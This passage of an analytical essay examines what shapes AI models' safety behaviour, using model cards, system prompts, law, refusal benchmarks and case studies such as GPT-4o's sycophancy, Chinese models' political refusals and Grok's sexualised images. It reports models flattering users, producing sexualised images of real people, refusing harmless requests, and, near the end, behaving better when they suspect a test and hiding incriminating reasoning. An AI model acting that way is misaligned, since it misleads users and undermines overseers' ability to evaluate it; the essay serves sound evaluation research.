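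The reply is that harm lists and test results shape what the texts say and how developers apply them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) supports this. It lists four usual reasons for revising the Spec: public complaints, problems seen during development and testing, changes to safety policy, and new capabilities or products. It also describes much of the writing as "translation" of existing behaviour, safety and policy work into a simpler form. For an earlier revision, OpenAI drew on real-world use and on pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules.

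The clearest example is the set of principles for teenagers that OpenAI added in December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) names these higher-risk areas:

- self-harm and suicide
- romantic or sexualised roleplay
- graphic or explicit content
- dangerous activities and substances
- body image and disordered eating
- requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour

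OpenAI already had safeguards in these areas, and the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. Nine months later, the Astra card had six test categories for teenagers that largely match the list, although emotional reliance had been added and secrets had no heading of its own. The specification and the harm list are closely related here, so it makes little sense to ask which produced the behaviour.

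Anthropic has published less evidence of this kind. It sought comments on the constitution from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and asked earlier Claude models for input, but its announcement doesn't mention red teams. According to the announcement, separate, more specific guidelines may cover medical advice, cybersecurity requests and jailbreaking strategies, and it would be hard to write useful guidance on jailbreaking without having seen some jailbreaks.

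The reply is stronger for harm lists than for red teamers. OpenAI's account shows that testing in general leads to revisions, but it doesn't connect any line of the Model Spec to a particular tester. It seems most likely that, at both companies, the texts determine most of what a model does, while harm lists mainly determine where the texts and training go into detail. For example, besides teaching Astra the Model Spec in general, OpenAI taught it to handle prompt injection and signs of mental health problems, which are both on OpenAI's harm list.

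A specification's influence should be easiest to see in subjects that no harm list covers, like the tobacco plan. The timing of a change in behaviour is a less reliable clue. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models, so a change just after a revision may not come from the new text. The Spec also often summarises existing policy, so OpenAI could have trained a model on a policy before publishing the wording.

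A model can also fail to follow its specification. OpenAI says that training may lag behind a revision, accidentally teach something inconsistent with the specification, or miss unusual situations. The model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. If a model breaks its specification in some area, the specification is not the source of that behaviour, and the other sources are more likely to explain it.

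### The system prompt

The effect of a system prompt is the easiest to identify, because it disappears when someone removes the prompt. Anthropic measured this effect for Claude Fable 5.1 by testing the model without a system prompt and then with a nearly final version of the claude.ai prompt. Neither test included the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so its classifiers can't explain the difference in results.

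| Test | No system prompt | Website's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, answered harmlessly | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single requests posing a risk of disordered eating, answered harmlessly | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm, handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |
| Long conversations on child safety, handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |
| Long conversations on elections, handled appropriately | 90% | 88% |
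| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

The prompt cut failures on single harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, but caused a few extra refusals. It didn't clearly help with elections, where the two results are within the margins of error. It also reversed the ranking of Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on single harmful requests. Without a prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, which scored 96.34%. On the website it did better, because Opus 5 rose only to 98.54%. Someone comparing the two on the website could easily conclude that Anthropic had trained more caution into Fable 5.1, when it had trained more into Opus 5.

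The wording of the system prompt also helps to identify the source of the behaviour. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes accepted self-harm as a way of coping and sometimes amplified people's bad experiences with crisis services. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains instructions against both, so the testers' findings affected the product.

The testers' earlier criticism of Claude Fable 5 for suggesting substitutes for self-harm may also have influenced training. Without a prompt, Fable 5.1 was less likely to suggest them than Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. We would expect this if the testers had influenced the next model's values. However, Fable 5.1's overall score for these conversations was only two points higher than Fable 5's, well within the margins of error.

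### The law

A behaviour that comes from a law may follow the law's categories, change at a border or depend on an oddly specific number. Fable 5.1's system prompt allows the model to reproduce song lyrics and poems first published before 1929. A red teamer would be unlikely to choose that year. It almost certainly comes from US copyright law, which protects published works of that age for 95 years, although by 2026 the legal cut-off had moved to 1931. The prompt's definition of a minor also varies by region, covering anyone under 18 and anyone older whose region still counts them as a minor.

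Differences in law don't explain every difference in a model's refusals between countries. Smuggling is illegal in both the United States and South Korea, for instance, but Llama 4 Maverick refused to help with it only in the American case.

Law often influences which harms developers test for. China's official list of risks is the most obvious case. Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns, which use thresholds from its legal compliance framework, are another. OpenAI's hard rules, which users and developers can't override, include prohibitions on breaking the law. When a law puts a harm on the list, the developer may still use red teaming to find and fix the model's failures. But the make-up of the team is then weaker evidence of why the developer cared, because any team would have had the same assignment.

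### Comparisons that separate the causes

The cleanest way to separate these sources is to change one and hold the others fixed.

**The same base model with different safety training.** Suppose a researcher took two base models and trained each in two ways, once with red-team data on eating disorders and once without. Here are some invented results for how often each version responds with concern:

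| Base model | Without the data | With the data |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 80% |
| Y | 60% | 90% |

The data adds 30 percentage points to each model, and starting from Y instead of X adds 10. Someone who saw only the 80% might attribute all of it to the red team's data, although 50 of those points would have been there without it.

Existing studies have done parts of this experiment. Bhatia and colleagues kept the base model fixed and changed the sample answers, while Christian and colleagues kept the preference data fixed and changed the base model. Both changes had lasting effects. Ali and colleagues changed whose ratings they used and got detectably different models. None of them compared two red teams that had written their own attacks.

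Someone who has a model's weights from before and after a stage of training can also look for traces of that training in the model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on a narrow subject biases this activity so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. Such a trace of the eating-disorder transcripts would be good evidence that the model was trained on them. It would probably be harder to find in a commercial model, since developers mix many subjects in training and seldom release intermediate versions.

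If two developers test for the same harm and their models behave differently, the list of harms can't explain the difference. Biological weapons are a standard concern, for example, yet some models refused almost none of RefusalBench's biology prompts and one refused nearly all of them. Similar behaviour in models whose developers have different lists would suggest that something else, such as similar pretraining data, produced the behaviour. Both comparisons should cover the definitions of the harms as well as the category names.

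Comparing models from one company holds more factors fixed. Anthropic wrote its constitution for all its mainline models, and it tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same 112 harmful computer tasks. Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. The gap is only nine tasks, so some of it may be due to chance. But if the gap is real, neither the constitution nor Anthropic's harm list is enough to explain how a particular model behaves.

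OpenAI tested each model with and without its system prompt, using agents in simulated offices where they could leak data or buy things without permission. In one version, the instructions included a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The table shows how often each model caused one of these unintended outcomes.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
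| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Most of Sol's restraint in the normal set-up came from the policy, while Astra was nearly as careful without it. The gap between the two models was 5 points with the policy and 15.4 points without it, and the larger gap is a better measure of how much their training differed.

Outsiders can often run this kind of comparison through a model's API, where they can leave out the system prompt, although the developer's classifiers may still be running.

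## Checking the reading against what the model does

Anyone who has read through a developer's documents will have some guesses about its model. Testing those guesses takes access to the model and a few days' work. Planning the test before sending any prompts helps, because it's easy to choose prompts that will confirm the guesses.

### A procedure

1. Write down a prediction for each harm, with a number and a reason, before testing anything.
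2. Choose some harms from the developer's list and some that aren't on it, of similar severity.
3. Write a harmful and a harmless version of each request.
4. Ask in several languages.
5. Have a mixed panel judge the replies by rules written in advance.
6. Compare the predictions with a baseline guess that ignores the red teaming.

Models probably refuse severe requests more often, whatever their developers tested. If the listed harms were bombs and child abuse and the unlisted ones were rude jokes, the list would seem to affect refusals even if it didn't. A few people who haven't seen the list can rate the requests for severity, and the tester can then compare listed and unlisted requests with similar ratings.

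Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a good method for writing paired requests in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked ten models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government. A request about Beijing and Shanghai also had a version about Washington and Atlanta and another about two fictional cities. If a model refuses one version and helps with another, its general level of caution can't be the reason. A harmful request and a harmless one can be almost as similar. One might ask how a patient can hide weight loss from her doctor, and the other how a doctor can tell that a patient is hiding it.

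A model card can be wrong about which languages its results cover. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 answered almost none of a set of harmful requests in six languages. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI disclosed that the results in its earlier cards had mistakenly covered only the English prompts. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. Some of the increase may come from the change of model, but the first card gave no evidence of how Grok 4 handled harmful requests in Arabic or Russian.

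The panel needs at least three options: the model helped, refused or deflected. Deflecting means replying without helping, for example by recommending an official website. Panel members shouldn't know which harms are on the developer's list. If there are too many replies for people to read, a model can judge them and people can check a sample. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers code every reply, then compared their verdicts with those of two people on 480 replies. Agreement was nearly perfect, with a kappa of 0.94.

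The baseline might be the previous model's score or the average score of several rival models. If the predictions are no more accurate than the baseline, studying the harm list has not improved them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a system card lists eating disorders and investment fraud, but not steroid misuse or stalking. Raters consider eating disorders about as severe as steroid misuse, and fraud about as severe as stalking. The tester predicts that the model will safely handle 95% of harmful requests about the listed harms and 70% about the unlisted ones. The baseline guess is 85% for every harm, the average of three rival models. The tester then sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests for each harm. All the figures in this table are invented except the 95% intervals, which are calculated from the results.

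| Harm | On the list? | Prediction | Handled safely | 95% interval | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | Yes | 95% | 93% | 86–97% | 22% |
| Investment fraud | Yes | 95% | 96% | 90–98% | 4% |
| Steroid misuse | No | 70% | 88% | 80–93% | 9% |
| Stalking | No | 70% | 74% | 65–82% | 6% |

The predictions missed by 2, 1, 18 and 4 points, an average of 6.25. The baseline missed by 8, 11, 3 and 11, an average of 8.25. So reading the card helped only slightly on average, and the baseline was much better for steroid misuse.

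Across both pairs, the model handled 94.5% of the listed requests safely and 81% of the unlisted ones. The gap is 13.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 20, so it's unlikely to be an accident of which requests the tester wrote. But most of the gap comes from one pair. Fraud and stalking differ by 22 points, while eating disorders and steroid misuse differ by 5, which could easily be chance. The tester therefore has good evidence that this model is weak on stalking but very little about unlisted harms in general. To learn about those, adding ten more harms would help more than adding a thousand prompts about stalking.

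In the first row, the model refused 22% of harmless requests about food and weight (last column), so part of its 93% may come from refusing anything that mentions dieting. Without the harmless versions, the tester would have credited the model with good judgment.

One hundred prompts per harm are enough to find a big weakness but not to rank good models. A tester would need about 435 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true pass rates of 90% and 95%. A perfect score on 100 prompts is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4%.

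These calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. If the tester thought of ten requests and reworded each ten times, the 100 prompts might carry little more information than ten. Nine successes out of ten would be compatible with any true rate from about 60% to 98%.

### Judges with different standards

The results also depend on what the judge counts as harmful, which researchers often don't specify. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the judge model.

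Eight automated judges then scored the same set of replies from two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For one kind of attack, the share of successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), though the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). A human annotator found almost no difference between the models.

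Both judges made mistakes, at least by the annotator's standard. The HarmBench classifier missed many replies containing fake news or fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the annotator didn't, and 32 of those appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool evaluates only the reply, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

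Other disagreements were about what harm means. In one example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that the story was false. The model did roughly what the user asked, but the reply is unlikely to harm anyone. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance from likely harm, and their annotator weighed the two differently by subject. For weapons or hacking, giving steps counted as a success even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news had to be capable of causing harm. Only one person labelled the replies, and others could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, so the labels are a reference point rather than definitive.

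The success rate also depended on the scoring cutoff. A judge rated replies from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when every score of 3 or more counted as a success, but 1.3% when only 5s counted.

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies to this attack. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator considered successful attacks. This suggests that researchers could improve a check with little extra work by running two or three automated judges and having the human panel read every reply on which they disagree. It also helps if the panel knows the subject. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

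### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A reader who knew the harm list could have predicted caution about weapons and self-harm, but would have had no basis for predicting whether the model would flatter users. A reader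 of the Model Spec would have done worse, because the Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy but the model was sycophantic.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Some expert testers also reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and a trial in which users seemed to like the model, and it released the update. So the right people had tested the model and noticed something, but OpenAI then gave their findings too little weight. A reader who judged the model by who had tested it would have been too optimistic.

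The flattery probably came from a part of training unrelated to red teaming. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but in its early assessment the company thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

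OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release. It was already researching emotional reliance, a related problem, but that research wasn't yet part of the launch process either. Both emotional reliance and mental health later became test categories, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 gives these scores, where higher is better:

| Model version | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
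|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |

The August version scored badly more than three months after the flattery incident, so a reader who took OpenAI's new concern as a sign of good behaviour would have been wrong that summer, though right about the October version seven weeks later. GPT-5.1 Instant then did slightly worse than the October version on both measures. The test conversations were difficult, so the August score doesn't mean that three-quarters of ordinary conversations about mental health went badly.

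OpenAI was still testing for emotional reliance in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor. OpenAI also wanted Astra not to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. The incident seems to have had a lasting effect on what the company tests, though ChatGPT's growing use for personal advice, which OpenAI mentioned in its account, might have led to the same tests anyway.

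"Sycophancy" on a harm list can also refer to quite different tests. xAI uses one from Anthropic in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4 scored 0.07, where lower is better. Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the version, even though xAI had trained it to be less sycophantic. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 improved to 0.04. The card also includes a second test, which compares the model's replies to users with opposite beliefs, such as that aliens are or aren't real, but there Grok 4.20 scored 0.35, almost the same as Grok 4's 0.36.

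Neither test is very close to what went wrong with GPT-4o. A model could correct a user's chemistry and still call a reckless business plan brilliant. Outsiders can also look beyond developers' tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, now includes a sycophancy benchmark, on which Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

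China's official list of 31 risks, which starts with political ones such as inciting separatism, is an unusually good test case because it is public and specific. The list is now part of a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard requires models to answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal or "unhealthy" content. A reader would therefore predict that a model will often refuse questions about sensitive Chinese politics, but rarely refuse questions about politics elsewhere or ordinary Chinese subjects.

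The first prediction holds up well. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, such as ones about regulations and historical events.

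The results from Liu and colleagues' paired requests confirm the second prediction. The table shows how often models refused in English when the requests differed only in place.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city, then refused to give the same help for Chinese cities. Because the requests were otherwise identical, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of overall refusal rates. Liu and colleagues also compared those rates, using political and nonpolitical requests of similar severity. The gap in caution between the Chinese models and the others was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for nonpolitical ones, but 17 of the 70 ways of dividing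 the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded.

The list was less useful for predicting which political requests the Chinese models would refuse. They refused 59.7% of requests for help organising other people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They also refused 53.7% of requests to organise peacefully in support of the government, which no heading on the list clearly covers. Political scientists who study Chinese censorship would have predicted this better, because earlier research had found that censors care more about collective action than about criticism.

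The models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Misclassification doesn't seem to explain these refusals. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping, three of the four correctly classified 95.2% of this criticism as involving no mobilisation. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests.

The third prediction, about ordinary Chinese subjects, did worse in at least one case. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. The standard lists geography and history among the subjects a model should not refuse to discuss. A single example can't show how common such mistakes are.

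The results also depend on the language of the request. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, though the difference was smaller than that between Chinese and foreign models. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from about 62 points in English to about 20 in Chinese. This was partly because the models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap again, but it remained smaller than in English. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how willing the models were to help in Chinese.

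Models also don't always refuse most in their developer's own language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures. Two Russian models refused very often in Russian, but DeepSeek, Qwen and France's Mistral refused most in Arabic. Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese. The Chinese companies' models did refuse more questions about Chinese figures than about others. The study sometimes counted a reply as a refusal when the model didn't recognise the person, so some of these refusals may reflect ignorance rather than censorship.

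The match between the list and the models' behaviour doesn't prove that the list caused the behaviour. Three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023, before the list of 31 risks appeared. Government rules from August 2023 contain very similar prohibitions and could have caused the refusals in the models that came after them. ChatGLM came out before those rules and refused least, which fits this explanation, but it also had academic origins, and one model is limited evidence. Decades of censorship have also removed material from the Chinese text that models learn from. The US models also refused more when a request concerned China, although nobody would expect them to follow the Chinese list.

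Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard, so what these companies already did may also have influenced some of its requirements.

### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's card for Grok 4, dated August 2025, describes a policy of refusing requests that show a clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking. Separate filters blocked some requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The Grok 4.1 card followed on 17 November with a similar list. Neither card reports a test of image generation, and neither lists sexualised images of real adults as a harm.

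Five weeks later, people were using Grok on the social network X to undress women in photographs. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed over 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% contained people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. In about 2% of all the images, a Google model estimated someone's age as 18 or younger.

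For adults, the harm list supported no prediction, so the correct entry would have been "unknown". A reader who took the near-zero rates of harmful answers in text as a sign of general restraint would have been badly wrong. For children, the list supported a prediction of great caution. The investigators' findings count against that prediction, although an image of a young-looking person isn't necessarily sexual and a model estimated the ages.

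Comparing harm lists could have exposed the gap. The Chinese standard has a heading for using someone's likeness without permission, and it requires test questions for every kind of output, including images and video. This shows that the harm was foreseeable, but not that Chinese image generators behave better.

Nine Reuters journalists later gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In mid-January Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. xAI's policy in text relied heavily on recognising bad intentions, which the reporters had stated in those 17 cases.

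The gap may exist because xAI thought of its model cards as covering only the language model and treated image generation as a separate product. xAI may also have chosen to be permissive. Grok had a "Spicy Mode", which suggests that the company wanted it to make some sexual content, though not necessarily of real people. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4.1 Fast to its customers, found it less safe than the other models it had evaluated for the same service, including on sexual content. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* warns that the model may produce explicit material more readily than others. This suggests that the permissiveness wasn't confined to the image tool, and that an outside test of text could have given some warning.

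On 14 January X announced new restrictions. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had put in place "technological measures" against editing real people into revealing clothing. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, describes the move as a response to a global backlash. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. The improvement therefore seems to have come from restrictions on one product, and is poor evidence that the underlying model had changed.

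When Reuters repeated its test in late January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%), down from 82% in the earlier test. With so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance, and Reuters couldn't determine the reason for it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that months later, WIRED still found explicit images of famous women that people had made with Grok's image generator.

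The scandal also changed xAI's published tests less than one might expect. The Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, mentions that the model can call the image generator on X or Grok's website, but still reports no test of the images. Outside evaluators tested an early version in various domains but focused on catastrophic risk. SpaceXAI's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* does have separate sections on child safety, self-harm and sycophancy.

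### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better because it suspects someone is testing it. In xAI's automated audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned this suspicion in 9% of cases, about the same as its two predecessors. xAI points out that a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. This is getting harder to rule out, since OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its private reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there.

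The more often a model recognises tests, the more its score can overstate how safely it behaves with real users. Suppose a model behaves safely 80% of the time with people it takes for real users, and always when it suspects a test. If it recognises 9% of the test prompts, it will score about 82%, which is close to the 80%. If it recognises 90% of them, it will score 98%, and the tester will badly overestimate its safety.

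Outsiders have some advantages here. They can use an ordinary account, write the way people usually do, with typos and irrelevant details, and put the harmful request in the middle of a longer conversation. The Reuters journalists used the public product and their own photographs, so little distinguished their requests to Grok from anyone else's. Where a model's reasoning is visible, the tester can also compare how it behaves in runs where it mentions a test and in runs where it doesn't. If the behaviour is similar, recognition is probably not inflating the score much, though the model could still suspect a test in the runs where it doesn't mention one.

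If a tester publishes the prompts, a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. A tester with 100 prompts per harm could publish 50 as examples and save the rest for a second round with the same judges and rules. For each round, the tester should record the date, the model version, the language and whether they used the app or the API. In mid-January, testing Grok on X instead of on its own website would have changed the result.
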